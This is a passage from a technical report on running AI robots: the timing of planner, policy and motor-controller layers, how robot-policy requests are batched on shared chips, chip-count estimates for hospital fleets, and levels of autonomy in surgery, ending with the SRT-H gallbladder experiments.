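Here C is the number of calculations, c is how many the chip can do per second, B is the number of bytes it has to fetch from memory, and b is how many it can fetch per second. A model that writes one token at a time has to refetch the weights it uses for every token. If a model uses 50 billion weights of two bytes each, a data-centre chip that fetches 8,000 gigabytes a second needs 12.5 milliseconds per token, so 800 tokens of reasoning take ten seconds. At 50 commands a second, the model has time for one token between commands. Spreading the weights over several chips helps, but robot policies are fast mostly because they are far smaller and compute a whole action chunk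 together.

### Three layers and one cup

Engineers therefore divide the work by speed. A planner takes seconds to make a decision, a policy takes tenths of a second to produce an action chunk, and a controller on the robot corrects the motors every few milliseconds. Robotics papers often call these layers System 2, System 1 and System 0, after psychologists' distinction between slow and fast thinking.

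Suppose a patient says "hand me the cup" to a nurse robot, and there are two cups on the table. The planner receives the words and a camera image. Over two seconds, it works out that the patient probably means the blue cup, which has water in it. It also works out that the robot has to pick the cup up, carry it over, and let go once the patient is holding it. It then sends the policy a short instruction to pick up the blue cup.

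The policy combines this instruction with the latest images. About a tenth of a second later, it outputs one second of movement as 50 target positions for the arm, and it computes the next set before these run out. If the patient knocks the table, the next set directs the arm to the cup's new position, and the planner doesn't have to do anything.

The controller has no information about cups. It receives a target angle for each joint, measures the actual angle, and sets the turning force of the motor. A common rule is

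τ = K(q* − q) − D·v

where τ is the turning force, q* the target angle, q the measured angle, v the speed of the joint, and K and D fixed numbers. The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the second slows it down so that it doesn't overshoot. When the arm lifts the full cup, the weight makes the joint lag behind its target, and the force increases within milliseconds. The controller can also stop the arm if it presses too hard against the patient's hand. A humanoid's controller has to keep the robot upright as well, and is often a small trained network.

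Once the cup is off the table, the planner checks the camera image and sends the next instruction. The whole handover might take three or four planner decisions, a few dozen action chunks and thousands of motor corrections.

### How much the planner hands over

The joint research team that tested Astra compared several ways of connecting it to Physical Intelligence's π0.5 policy on RoboDojo, a difficult set of simulated tasks. π0.5 succeeded 6.9% of the time on its own. When Astra set the goals and π0.5 carried them out unsupervised, the rate was 5.8%, so a good planner did not help a policy that was bad at the movements. The success rate rose to 25.8% when Astra reviewed the proposed movements four at a time and could change or reject them before the robot moved. Reviewing every movement separately used almost three times as many tokens and had a slightly lower success rate of 23.6%.

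The simulated tasks suited a slow reviewer because they limited the number of movements but not thinking time. In a prototype test, the world kept changing while Astra reasoned, so its observations could be out of date before the robot acted.

Huh, Gu and colleagues at Stanford and Caltech presented *HomeBody* in September 2026. It connects Astra, the planner, to a Unitree G1 humanoid robot through a library of five skills: picking up an object, placing it, opening a drawer, picking something out of a drawer, and walking to a location. Astra chooses a skill and a target, such as an object in the camera image, with no trained action policy between the planner and the skills. The skill performs the movement, corrects small errors using the camera, tries again if necessary, and returns the result to Astra, which then chooses the next skill.

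Astra also needs a record of things the robot can't currently see. The robot first explored the kitchen, which was new to it, from viewpoints Astra chose, and Astra built a simulated copy of the room from the recordings. A person later said they had forgotten their medicine and asked the robot to fetch it. The medicine was out of view, but HomeBody found the correct drawer from its stored images, opened it with its right hand and gave the person the medicine. It then threw away a spoiled carton with its left hand. In another run, it tidied coffee bags and cartons around the same kitchen.

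Videos of successful runs don't show the success rate, and these runs were slow. iFeng's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026) notes that the footage was heavily sped up. HomeBody can also use only the movements in its library. A robot with a skill for opening drawers can't necessarily open a cupboard, whereas a VLA might be able to because it has learned similar movements.

Language models can partly get around this by writing the fast programs themselves. *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026) treats Astra as a coding agent and finds that giving it reusable programs that respond to sensor feedback saves time. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models practised each task five times with a simulated G1 and kept only their notes and code. A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, then succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. It was perfect at playing a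 toy piano and adding on an abacus. Loading a dishwasher was much harder. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the rack in 90 episodes.

Google DeepMind keeps the trained policy. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes the planner as a high-level brain that passes movement to any VLA a developer connects. The planner treats the VLA as a tool, as it does web search or a robot's navigation software. It receives continuous video and works out the next step while the robot carries out the current one, which removes many of the pauses. In one demonstration, it directed Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, to fetch a packet of popcorn.

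ER 2 outputs text, so it can't move a joint without other software. Its timing also isn't precise enough to do the policy's job. When asked to find a moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was off by 0.96 seconds on average, which is enough time for 48 commands at 50 a second. It correctly sorted video frames into five levels of task progress 57.4% of the time. An error of a second could overfill a cup, though it matters little in deciding when to start the next step.

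### Moving while the next movement is being computed

Even a fast policy takes longer to run than the gap between two commands. The simplest solution is synchronous execution, in which the robot performs part of a chunk of actions, then stops until the next chunk is ready. In asynchronous execution, the computer starts computing the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. The robot doesn't have to stop, but each new chunk is based on images taken before the robot's most recent movements.

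Engineers measure this lag in control steps:

d = floor(inference time / control period)

At 50 Hz, the control period is 20 milliseconds, so the robot carries out one command every 20 milliseconds. If a policy takes 76 milliseconds to produce a new chunk, then d = floor(76 / 20) = 3, where "floor" means rounding down. The robot has carried out three more commands by the time the chunk is ready, so the first three commands in that chunk are already too late. For an 18.56-second call to Astra, d is 928.

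Skipping the late commands can cause a jolt. If the current chunk takes the arm around the left of a vase and the new one takes it around the right, switching mid-movement makes the arm change direction suddenly. Averaging the two chunks doesn't help, because the averaged path can run into the vase, as with the demonstrations around a cup.

Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, solve this with real-time chunking, which needs no further training of the policy. The method fixes the commands that the robot will certainly have carried out by the time the new chunk is ready, and the flow-matching process fills in the rest so that it continues smoothly from them. With a chunk of 50 commands, a delay of 6 and a new chunk every 25 commands, the first 6 are fixed. The next 19 overlap with the old plan and stay close to it at first, then gradually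 less so. The last 25 have no such constraint.

The team tested the method with π0.5 on a pair of real robot arms. The six tasks included lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and making a bed. The team ran 480 episodes, which took 28 hours of robot time. A local network connected the robot to the computer, and the researchers added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay to imitate a larger model or a distant server.

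| Method | No added delay (d ≈ 6) | 100 ms added (d ≈ 11) | 200 ms added (d ≈ 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time chunking | Ran | Ran, no loss of performance | Ran, no loss of performance |
| Synchronous: stop and wait | Ran | Slower | Slower still |
| Averaging overlapping chunks, new chunk every 25 commands | Ran | Failed | Failed |
| Averaging overlapping chunks, new chunk as often as possible | Ran | Failed | Failed |

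Both averaging methods made the arms swing so violently that they triggered the robot's protective stop. Real-time chunking completed the most work per minute at every delay, although its lead was statistically significant only with the added delays. It was also faster than the synchronous method even after the researchers subtracted the pauses, which suggests that the robot made fewer mistakes. Final scores differed most clearly on the candle task, the only one that allowed no second attempt.

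### Smooth movement and quick reactions

A robot can move smoothly and still react late. In *FASTER*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked out how long a robot takes to respond to a sudden event. Let T be the inference time and E the time the robot spends carrying out commands from one chunk before switching to the next. The robot responds after T if the event happens just before the policy takes its images, but if it happens just after, the response has to wait for the next round.

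| Execution | Fastest reaction | Slowest reaction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | T | 2T + E | 1.5T + 0.5E |
| Asynchronous | T | T + E | T + 0.5E |

If T is 100 milliseconds and the robot carries out 25 commands at 50 Hz, E is 500 milliseconds. The average reaction takes 400 milliseconds with synchronous execution and 350 with asynchronous, so removing the pauses saves only 50 milliseconds. Switching to a new chunk after every five commands reduces the average to 150 milliseconds, but the computer must then run the policy continuously.

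With 25 commands between chunks, the 200 milliseconds of added delay would slow the average reaction from 350 to 550 milliseconds. A shirt on a table doesn't move in that time, so the robot can fold it just as well, but a falling cup would hit the floor before the robot reacted.

Lu and colleagues reduce T by working on the most urgent commands first. A flow-matching policy usually refines the whole chunk in about ten steps before the robot can start moving. Their version completes the first command in one step and sends it immediately, then refines the later ones while the robot moves. This was fast enough for a robot to play table tennis.

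### On the robot, in the building or in a distant data centre

A policy's speed depends heavily on where it runs. *EagleVLA* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) timed π0.5 on several devices. The last column gives the resulting d at 50 Hz.

| Device | Typical place | Maximum power | Time per chunk | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin | On the robot | 50 W | 1,421 ms | 71 |
| Jetson Thor | On the robot | 130 W | 458 ms | 22 |
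| RTX A6000 | Workstation or server | 300 W | 128 ms | 6 |
| RTX 4090 | Workstation or server | 450 W | 76 ms | 3 |

A chunk of 50 commands lasts one second at 50 Hz, so a robot using the Orin would finish each chunk and then stand still for at least 0.4 seconds. Real-time chunking can't prevent this, because it works only if the delay is at most half the chunk, or 25 commands. The Thor only just meets that limit. With better software, though, Yang and colleagues made control on the Orin 14.7 times faster than with a basic installation, partly by predicting how the scene would change while the model was computing.

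Putting the fastest graphics card on the robot drains the battery quickly. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the battery lasted a sixth as long with an RTX 4090 as with the Orin. A 500-watt-hour battery would run the RTX 4090 alone at full power for little more than an hour.

A server in the building runs on mains power, and the network adds little delay. The local network in Black and colleagues' experiment added 10 to 20 milliseconds. Three uncompressed camera images of the size π0 uses total about 3.6 megabits, which takes 36 milliseconds to send at 100 megabits a second, or under 4 at a gigabit. The RTX 4090 is about 380 milliseconds faster than the Thor, so it would still be faster overall even over quite a slow connection.

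A server 1,000 kilometres away adds at least 10 milliseconds of delay, because light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through glass fibre and the signal has to go there and back. Equipment along the route usually adds more. This hardly affects a planner that takes seconds, but a controller that corrects the motors every millisecond would have to be within 100 kilometres, even if its computer took no time at all.

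| | On the robot | In the building | Distant data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network delay | None | Around 10 to 20 ms on a good local network | Tens of milliseconds or more, and less predictable |
| Power | Limited by the battery and by heat | Hundreds of watts per graphics card | Many chips can share one model |
| Suitable model | Motor controller, small policy | Policy with several billion weights | Large reasoning model |
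| If the connection drops | Carries on | Robot finishes its chunk, then needs a local fallback | The same, and the planner is unavailable too |

When the connection to a remote policy drops, the robot has at most a second of movement left. An arm on a table can then hold its position, but a humanoid in mid-step can't. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, writes that Astra is far too large to run on a robot, so a robot would probably still need a small local model for when the internet fails. That model might only have to put down what the robot is holding, step back and call someone, rather than finish the job.

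### Which parts of the four jobs can be remote

Each job contains decisions that can wait and movements that can't.

For a game character, conversation and long-term plans can come from a distant data centre, because a pause of about a second seems natural in speech. Fighting and steering need a policy on the player's computer or a nearby game server. The game's software takes the place of the motor controller. If the connection drops, the character can stand idle or follow a simple script.

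A remote planner can set the order of a nurse robot's visits and answer patients' questions. A server in the hospital could run the policy for handling cups and blankets. The robot itself has to control balance, grip force and stopping on contact. It also has to handle the first response to a falling patient, because even the 350-millisecond average in the earlier example is a long time in a fall.

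In surgery, a remote model could study scans before the operation and suggest the next stage during it. The policy that moves the instruments should run in the operating theatre or the next room, with force limits in the instruments' own controller. Losing the connection is more dangerous here than on the ward, because an instrument that stops inside a patient who is still breathing and bleeding may not be safe. The local equipment therefore needs a way to withdraw the instrument or hand control to a surgeon.

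Traffic control can rely more on remote computing than the other physical jobs can. A distant model could time a city's signals, because a plan that arrives two seconds late does little harm. The equipment at each junction still has to prevent conflicting green lights, and it needs a stored timetable for when the connection fails. An air traffic planner could also run far from the airport, but the last-second collision warning has to come from equipment on the aircraft.

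The timing allows this division, but developers don't permit all of it today. In *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to use the planner for safety-critical work such as healthcare and transportation, which excludes nursing, surgery and traffic control.

Some researchers expect the layers to merge. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model could well become good at both reasoning and movement. Astra would have to become much faster to do both. A hundredfold speedup would cut an 18.56-second call to 186 milliseconds, or nine control steps. That is within the range of today's policies but still far too slow to correct a motor. The middle layer might therefore disappear, as it already has in HomeBody, while the fastest layer stays on the robot.

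One model could then do the reasoning for many bodies, either through separate instances or as a shared planner, but it would do only part of each physical job. If the patient stumbles while reaching for the cup, the robot's first movement comes from a controller that contains none of the planner's weights and would respond the same way if a different model were doing the planning.

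## How many robots one server can run at the same time

The chunk times in the last section came from robots that each had their own chip. An RTX 4090 takes 76 milliseconds to compute a chunk, so if a robot needs one new chunk a second, the chip is idle more than 90% of the time. A hospital that bought a chip for each of fifty robots would waste most of the money it spent on them. It could instead use a server in which each chip runs many robots. These robots are still unconnected instances, even though they share a chip and one copy of the weights.

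### One set of weights, many requests

To run a model, a chip fetches the weights from memory a block at a time and multiplies them by the numbers it is processing. With batching, it collects requests from several robots, fetches each block once, and applies it to every request before fetching the next block. Each robot's images, instruction and half-computed movements stay separate.

The formula that Jiang and colleagues use for a single request extends to a batch of n requests:

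t(n) = max(nC / c, (W + nK) / b)

Here C is the number of calculations for one robot, W is the size of the weights, and K is the size of one robot's own data. As before, c is the number of calculations the chip can do per second, and b is the number of bytes it can fetch per second. When the chip spends most of its time fetching weights, the second term is larger and an extra robot adds almost no delay. Once the calculations take longer than the fetching, each extra robot adds the full time its calculations take.

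Bansal, He and colleagues (2026) timed two VLAs on two data-centre chips in *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving*. The rates in brackets are calculated from those times.

| Robots in the batch | π0.5 on an L40S | π0.5 on an H100 | GR00T N1.7 on an L40S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 ms (14 chunks a second) | 42 ms (24) | 72 ms (14) |
| 3 | 142 ms (21) | 66 ms (45) | 84 ms (36) |
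| 5 | 211 ms (24) | 87 ms (57) | 101 ms (50) |

Batching requests from more robots raises both throughput and delay. On the L40S, π0.5 produces 1.7 times as many chunks per second with a batch of five, but each robot waits 2.9 times as long. Most of the throughput gain comes with the first three robots. GR00T, NVIDIA's robot model, spends more of its time fetching weights, so a batch of five produces 3.6 times as many chunks per second with only 1.4 times the delay.

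Waiting an extra fifth of a second doesn't change a chatbot's answer, but it makes a robot's next chunk of commands worse, because the chunk is based on an older image. If the robot runs out of commands while it waits, it stops, which engineers call starvation.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints*, measured the effect of delay at X Square Robot, a company with hundreds of robots at work. They added delays to the model's answers while a robot turned parcels over and pushed them onto a conveyor. The robot completed 1,920 parcels an hour with no added delay, 1,812 with 100 milliseconds and 1,352 with 200 milliseconds (29.6% fewer than with no delay). In a separate test, the average number of attempts needed to flip a parcel rose from 1.05 to 1.75 when the added delay was 350 milliseconds. Both tests were small, but they show that late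 answers make a robot fail more often as well as work more slowly.

### How the deadline sets the number of robots

*Serving Agentic Robot Fleets* (He, 2026), a study carried out at Huawei and released in November, measured how many robots a chip can serve at different deadlines. In the first test, a robot succeeded in 74 of 80 simulated episodes of table-top work. GPT-6 Astra was the planner, and one of its tools was a version of π0.5 specialised for these tasks. The study then tested the two layers separately on H800 chips.

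For the policy, He simulated robots that each carried out five commands while waiting for the next five. A chip passed the test if its robots were left without a command no more than 1% of the time.

| Time covered by each chunk | Robots on one H800 | Robots on two H800s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 1 | Fewer than 8 |
| 0.5 s | 8 | 16 |
| 1 s | At least 32 | At least 32 |

Relaxing the deadline from 0.25 seconds to one second raised capacity at least 32 times. The H800 took 160 milliseconds to compute a chunk for one robot and 249 milliseconds for eight, so it could serve eight robots within 0.25 seconds only if their requests arrived together. In practice, robots send requests at different times. If a second robot's request arrives just after the chip has started on the first, it waits up to 160 milliseconds and then needs another 160 for its own chunk, for a total of up to 320. A one-second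 deadline gives a request time to wait for one batch to finish and join the next.

He doubled the number of robots from one test to the next, so the true limit at 0.5 seconds could be from 8 to 15. The longer deadlines also came from slower robots. Five commands last a second only if the robot carries out five commands a second, far fewer than the 50 a second of the robots in the last section. A faster robot could have the same deadline if it used longer chunks, but it would then carry out more commands based on each old image.

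### Choosing which robot to serve first

Robots doing different jobs run out of commands at different rates. Bansal and colleagues' server, Armory, therefore keeps a running estimate of how many commands each robot has left, which chunks are on their way to it, and how long the network takes. While the chip is busy with one batch, Armory simulates the possible next batches and gives each a score:

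score = (1 / f) · Σⱼ wⱼ Δiⱼ / t(n)

Here Δiⱼ is the number of commands robot j would carry out without starving, f is the number of commands per second, and t(n) is the time the batch would take. The weight wⱼ lets an operator give some robots priority. As soon as the chip is free, Armory sends it the highest-scoring batch found so far and starts searching for the next. Simulating two or three batches ahead worked slightly worse than simulating one.

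Suppose robot A has 100 milliseconds of commands left and robot B has 600. On the L40S, a batch with both takes 110 milliseconds, so A would stand still for 10 milliseconds. Serving A alone takes 73 milliseconds, and B can safely wait for the next batch. A server that always filled its batches would make A stop unnecessarily.

The team tested Armory with ten real robot arms sharing one L40S GPU. In the most informative test, nine arms sorted toy bricks into bins, while the tenth picked moving bricks off a turntable and needed new chunks twice as often.

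| Rule for choosing the batch | Turntable arm, bricks a minute | Each bin arm, bricks a minute | All ten arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take turns | 2.0 | 9.0 | 83.3 |
| Serve the arms closest to running out | 3.7 | 8.8 | 83.0 |
| Armory, with the turntable arm's weight at 5 | 8.3 | 10.0 | 98.7 |

The total rose by 18%, and the turntable arm sorted four times as many bricks as when the arms took turns. Each result comes from only three one-minute runs. Better scheduling alone can't explain why the bin arms also sorted more bricks, because they ran out of commands more often. Bansal and colleagues suspect a side effect of Armory, whose chunks tended to start from their first command and so caused fewer jolts.

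With five arms at the turntable and five at the bins, the total hardly changed. The turntable arms rose from 3.1 to 6.1 bricks a minute, and the bin arms fell from 9.4 to 6.5. When all ten arms sorted into bins, the simple rules did about as well as Armory. Scheduling can protect one robot whose work is urgent, such as a nurse robot steadying a patient, but it can't do much when half the robots have urgent work.

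It also can't add capacity. In simulation, robots with urgent tasks ran out of commands about 1% of the time when two shared the server and about 37% of the time when ten did. The ten completed more tasks in total, but each completed over a third fewer than each of the two. Distance from the server mattered less. Performance stayed high with network delays of 50 to 100 milliseconds in each direction, and irregular delays made little difference because the robots had commands in reserve.

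### Several models on one chip

A hospital would probably want different models for lifting, cleaning and fetching. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Chanpaisit and colleagues, 2026) describes Robion, a server built for this situation. Most VLAs are small enough for a data-centre chip to hold several. They first process the images and the instruction, which takes a lot of calculation, and then generate the movement, which depends more on memory speed. Robion runs the first stage for one group of robots while it runs the second for the previous group.

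Without a limit, the first stage would occupy every processor on the chip and the second would have to wait. Robion restricts the first stage to some of the processors, for example 168 of 188, and chooses the number from a table of timings it makes beforehand. It also serves the requests closest to their deadlines first.

In the largest test, four RTX 6000 Pro chips held eight models, four variants each of two VLAs, and served 64 robots with 98% of the answers on time. An answer was on time if it took no longer than the same model would need on a Jetson Thor, the robot-mounted computer from the last section, which was 156 milliseconds for one VLA and 117 for the other. The requests were simulated, and no robot had to complete a task. The team also estimated that, with 24 robots per model, moving the server to a distant data centre would lower the share of answers on time by about a fifth.

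Robion's rule for dividing robots among chips is useful for planning. If a chip can serve at most Cᵢ robots of type i, and rᵢ of them use it, then

Σᵢ rᵢ / Cᵢ ≤ 1

One chip running one of the VLAs could serve 27 robots if each sent one request a second, 16 if each sent two, or 9 if each sent four. Eight robots sending two requests a second each would therefore use half a chip.

### One shared model with an adapter for each robot

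Robion can batch requests only if they are for the same model. Wen, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *MotionServe*, avoid this limit by making each robot's policy an adapter on a shared model. For a block of shared weights W₀, robot j uses

Wⱼ = W₀ + γⱼ Bⱼ Aⱼ

where Bⱼ and Aⱼ are two thin blocks of numbers and γⱼ sets the strength of the change. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a thickness of 8, the adapter adds only 65,536, or 0.4%. The chip applies W₀ to the whole batch and then adds each robot's own small correction. The robots are specialised variants of one model, yet they can share a batch as identical copies do.

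Sharing one model saves a lot of memory. An H200 chip could hold 43 complete copies of the smaller VLA in the study, or one shared copy with 3,114 adapters. For the larger VLA, it could hold 9 complete copies, or one shared copy with 111 adapters.

MotionServe also delays some requests on purpose. Suppose a chunk takes 80 milliseconds to compute. Robot A sends a request with 500 milliseconds of commands left, and 20 milliseconds later robot B sends one with 100 milliseconds left. If the chip has already started on A, B gets its answer 40 milliseconds too late. The server can avoid this by holding A's request, serving B first, and then putting A in a batch with the next robot.

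With 96 simulated robots on one H200, MotionServe cut the average time a robot stood still per episode from 4.9 to 2.8 seconds for one VLA and from 20.0 to 13.5 seconds for the other, compared with the best other method. Success rates rose by 9.0 and 2.3 percentage points. Part of the improvement came from changing when each robot requested a new chunk. On long tasks, one VLA succeeded 51.4% of the time if the robot sent new images after 5 of the chunk's 30 actions and 80.4% if it waited until the end. The best rate, 85.4%, came from sending them when the first distinct movement in the chunk was complete.

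But the robots were slow. Each action took between 0.1 and 2 seconds, so a chunk of 30 took between 3 seconds and a minute. A robot that has to catch a falling patient couldn't wait that long.

### What counts as serving a robot

Zhang and colleagues propose a common measure, effective robot capacity: the largest number of robots a chip can serve at once within stated limits on delay and errors. Their own server, XInfer, moves each request to its next stage as soon as the request is ready, while Robion keeps groups of requests in step. On the same chip, XInfer served 24 robots with π0.5, and the team's reconstruction of Robion served 19.

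| Test | Chip | Robots on one chip | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| He | H800 | 1, 8 or at least 32 | Starved at most 1% of the time, with 0.25, 0.5 or 1 s per chunk |
| Adamopoulos and colleagues | RTX 6000 Pro | About 20 on average | 98% of answers within 50 to 156 ms, depending on the model |
| Zhang and colleagues | Consumer Blackwell chip | 15 to 24, depending on the model | Typical (median) answer within 150 ms, no errors |
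| Wen and colleagues | H200 | 96 | No limit; robots stood still for 2.8 or 13.5 s per episode |

Most of the variation in the number of robots comes from the conditions in the last column rather than from the chips. A limit on the median allows almost half of the answers to be late, which may be acceptable for parcels. When Zhang and colleagues replayed the changing deadlines of real parcel handling and required 95% of answers to be on time, the capacity of one of their models fell from 18 robots to 14. A hospital would have to set its own condition before these numbers were of much use to it.

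### When the planner's memory fills up

The planner has a different limit. In He's 80 episodes, a call to Astra took a median of 7.78 seconds, and the slowest took 48 seconds. Between calls, the robot moved for a median of one second. Every image and tool result stayed in the context, which had a median length of 78,000 tokens and reached 215,000, but a typical call added only about 3,300 tokens to it and produced 144.

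A server stores the intermediate results of its earlier reading in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to reread the whole context. Each robot has its own cache, which takes up memory on the chip until the episode ends. Astra's weights are not public, so He measured the effect on the open model Qwen3.6-27B instead, running it on four H800s with the same pattern of calls as Astra. With 130,000 tokens of context, a call took about 1.7 seconds if the cache was still in memory and about 6.8 seconds if the server had deleted it.

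When memory is full, the server deletes the cache that has gone unused the longest. If four robots call in turn and the server has room for only three caches, every robot loses its cache before its next call. When robot 4 calls, the server deletes robot 1's cache. Robot 1 calls next, so the server has to rebuild its cache, and deletes robot 2's to make room just before robot 2 calls. In one of He's tests, 28 sessions of 100,000 tokens all kept their caches, but with 32 sessions none did.

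The same thing happened with the simulated fleet. With 20 robots, the server completed about 2.4 planner calls a second, so each robot got a decision about every eight seconds. With 32 robots, it completed 0.6 calls a second, and each robot waited almost a minute for each decision. The chips were busier with 32 robots, processing twice as many input tokens a minute, but they produced about a seventh as much output because they spent their time reprocessing old contexts.

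With 24 robots, four of six half-hour runs slowed down, but only after 8 to 20 minutes. A hospital that tested its server for five minutes might therefore not discover the problem until the robots were working on the ward.

Limiting how many robots can have an episode in progress solves this problem. With 32 robots and a limit of 16, the server returned to about 2.2 calls a second and completed 5.0 to 5.6 episodes a minute, compared with 1.3 without a limit. For 48 robots, a limit of 20 worked best. An automatic controller was meant to lower the limit whenever the server was overloaded, but it never did so in 80 decisions. It reacted only when a memory gauge was high, and that gauge didn't count stored caches.

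With a limit of 16, half of the 32 robots are waiting to start at any moment. This does no harm if the next job is to tidy a shelf, but a patient who has just called for help can't wait for another robot to finish. An operator would have to keep some places free for urgent jobs, which lowers the number of robots the server can support. The test also replayed recorded calls, so a completed episode means that the planner answered every call, not that a robot finished the task.

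### A hospital with 52 robots

These measurements allow a rough estimate for a hospital. Suppose it has 4 robots that work directly with patients and need a new chunk every 0.25 seconds, 16 that handle equipment and need one every 0.5 seconds, and 32 that fetch and tidy and need one every second. Using Robion's rule with He's capacities, the number of H800s for the policy is

4/1 + 16/8 + 32/32 = 4 + 2 + 1 = 7

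The planner needs more chips. Each four-chip server can handle 20 robots, so 52 robots need three servers, or 12 chips. That brings the total to 19 chips. With only two planner servers, 12 robots would have to wait whenever all 52 had work to do.

The four robots that work with patients make up a thirteenth of the fleet but use more than half of the policy chips. If 0.5 seconds were enough for them too, they would need only half a chip.

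The estimate leaves out network delay, which was absent from the tests by He. A robot with a 0.25-second deadline and a chip to itself has about 90 milliseconds left for the network, but robots that share chips may have less. The estimate also assumes that all the robots use one version of π0.5, and it includes no spare chips in case one fails. It uses the stand-in model as the planner, but Astra is probably much larger and would need more chips for each robot.

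None of the 52 robots performs surgery. Even with its own chip, a robot that starts a new chunk every 0.25 seconds takes about 0.29 seconds on average to react to a sudden event, by the formula from Lu and colleagues in the last section. Surgery would probably need a faster policy on a reserved chip, as well as the instruments' own controllers.

### A million robots

In the same proportions, a million robots would need about 135,000 chips for the policy and 200,000 for the planner. The research group Epoch AI counts the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, and an H800 is roughly one of these. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that companies had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were running. A million robots would use about 2% of the running total. The share is probably smaller now, since the world's stock tripled during 2025.

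An H800 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies the power of the chips by 2.5 to include servers, networks and cooling, which gives about 0.6 gigawatts for the million robots, not counting the power they need to move. By the same method, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, close to the peak demand of New York State. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI alone was using 1.9 gigawatts by then.

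The result depends heavily on two assumptions, as a few variations show.

| Assumption | Chips for a million robots | Share of chips running at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the hospital | 335,000 | 2% |
| Every robot has a 1 s deadline | 231,000 | 1.4% |
| Every robot has a 0.25 s deadline | 1.2 million | 7.5% |
| Hospital mix, planner needs ten times as many chips | 2.1 million | 13% |

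Existing chips could run even the most computationally demanding of these, but current users would have to give up a noticeable share of the chips.

Similar estimates for AI workers without bodies differ widely. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) concludes that OpenAI's chips could run tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks. It notes that another method, based on how many calculations a human brain might perform, gives about 100,000, some 500 times fewer. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (01.me, 2026) puts the number for the whole world's chips at about 6.8 million. *Compute as People* (caseymilkweed) estimates that the chips could replace about 1% of the world's knowledge workers, even if language models could do every office task.

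At the hospital's ratio of robots to chips, the 16 million running chips could control about 48 million robots if they did nothing else. That is several times 01.me's figure for digital employees, even though a robot needs a policy as well as a planner. The small stand-in planner probably explains much of the difference. The robot estimate has the advantage of being based on real planner calls and action chunks, but those calls came from simulated tasks that usually involved less than half a minute of movement.

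The 200,000 planner chips could be in distant data centres, where most AI chips already are, but most of the 135,000 policy chips would have to be in or near the buildings where the robots work. Many hospitals would therefore have to buy their own.

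## Surgery and nursing

Even with enough chips, a hospital still needs a model that can do surgery and nursing. An operation is a sequence of precise movements inside one patient, and an early mistake can ruin every later step. A nurse's shift consists of hundreds of short jobs for several patients, who may all need something at once.

### How much of an operation a robot can do

Robots already take part in millions of operations, but nearly always as tools. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million procedures with Intuitive's da Vinci robots in 2025, sitting at a console while the instruments copied their hand movements. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Gastric Cancer Surgery* compares autonomy in surgery to the six levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. A common version of the surgical scale looks like this:

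| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Copies the surgeon's hand movements | Makes every movement |
| 1: assistance | Steadies or limits the surgeon's movements | Stays in control throughout |
| 2: task autonomy | Carries out one task, such as a row of stitches | Chooses the task and starts it |
| 3: conditional autonomy | Proposes a plan and carries it out | Approves the plan and can take over |
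| 4: high autonomy | Makes medical decisions and operates | Supervises |
| 5: full autonomy | Performs the whole operation | Nothing |

Most commercial systems are still at level 0, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*.

A robot's level of autonomy depends on who makes the decisions, so a robot doing an easy job can still have a fairly high level. In keyhole surgery, where surgeons work through small holes in the skin, one of the easier jobs is holding the camera. The robot has to follow the instruments and anticipate the next step, but it doesn't cut anything. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes software that controlled the view for entire operations on living bodies, with a lower reported workload than when a person assisted. Holding tissue aside takes a steady, gentle force. Clipping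 and cutting also require the robot to recognise the right structure among others that look similar. Stopping a bleed requires it to work fast while blood hides the source.

### SRT-H and the eight gallbladders

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a robot on the clipping and cutting part of a gallbladder removal (*SRT-H* project page, 2025). This part has 17 steps, such as grabbing the gallbladder and placing the second clip on the left tube.

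In SRT-H, an upper network uses the camera images to write an instruction in words, and a lower network turns the instruction into movements of the robot's arms. One kind of instruction names the next step, and the other, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", corrects a mistake. A marker indicates which of the two the lower network should follow.

The team recorded about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders. *Doctors at Stanford, Johns Hopkins, and Optosurgical operate on animal organs* reports a total of around 17 hours, so the average demonstration lasted a few seconds. In some, the operator deliberately put the robot into a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and then showed it how to recover.

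Recovery matters because errors accumulate. If each step goes wrong with probability e, and the robot repairs a share r of its mistakes, the chance of completing 17 steps is

P = (1 − e(1 − r))¹⁷

With a 5% error rate and no repairs, the robot would finish 42% of operations. If it repaired nine in ten mistakes, it would finish 92%. In one of the team's videos, the clip applier approaches both tubes at once, and a correction from the upper network makes it clip only one.

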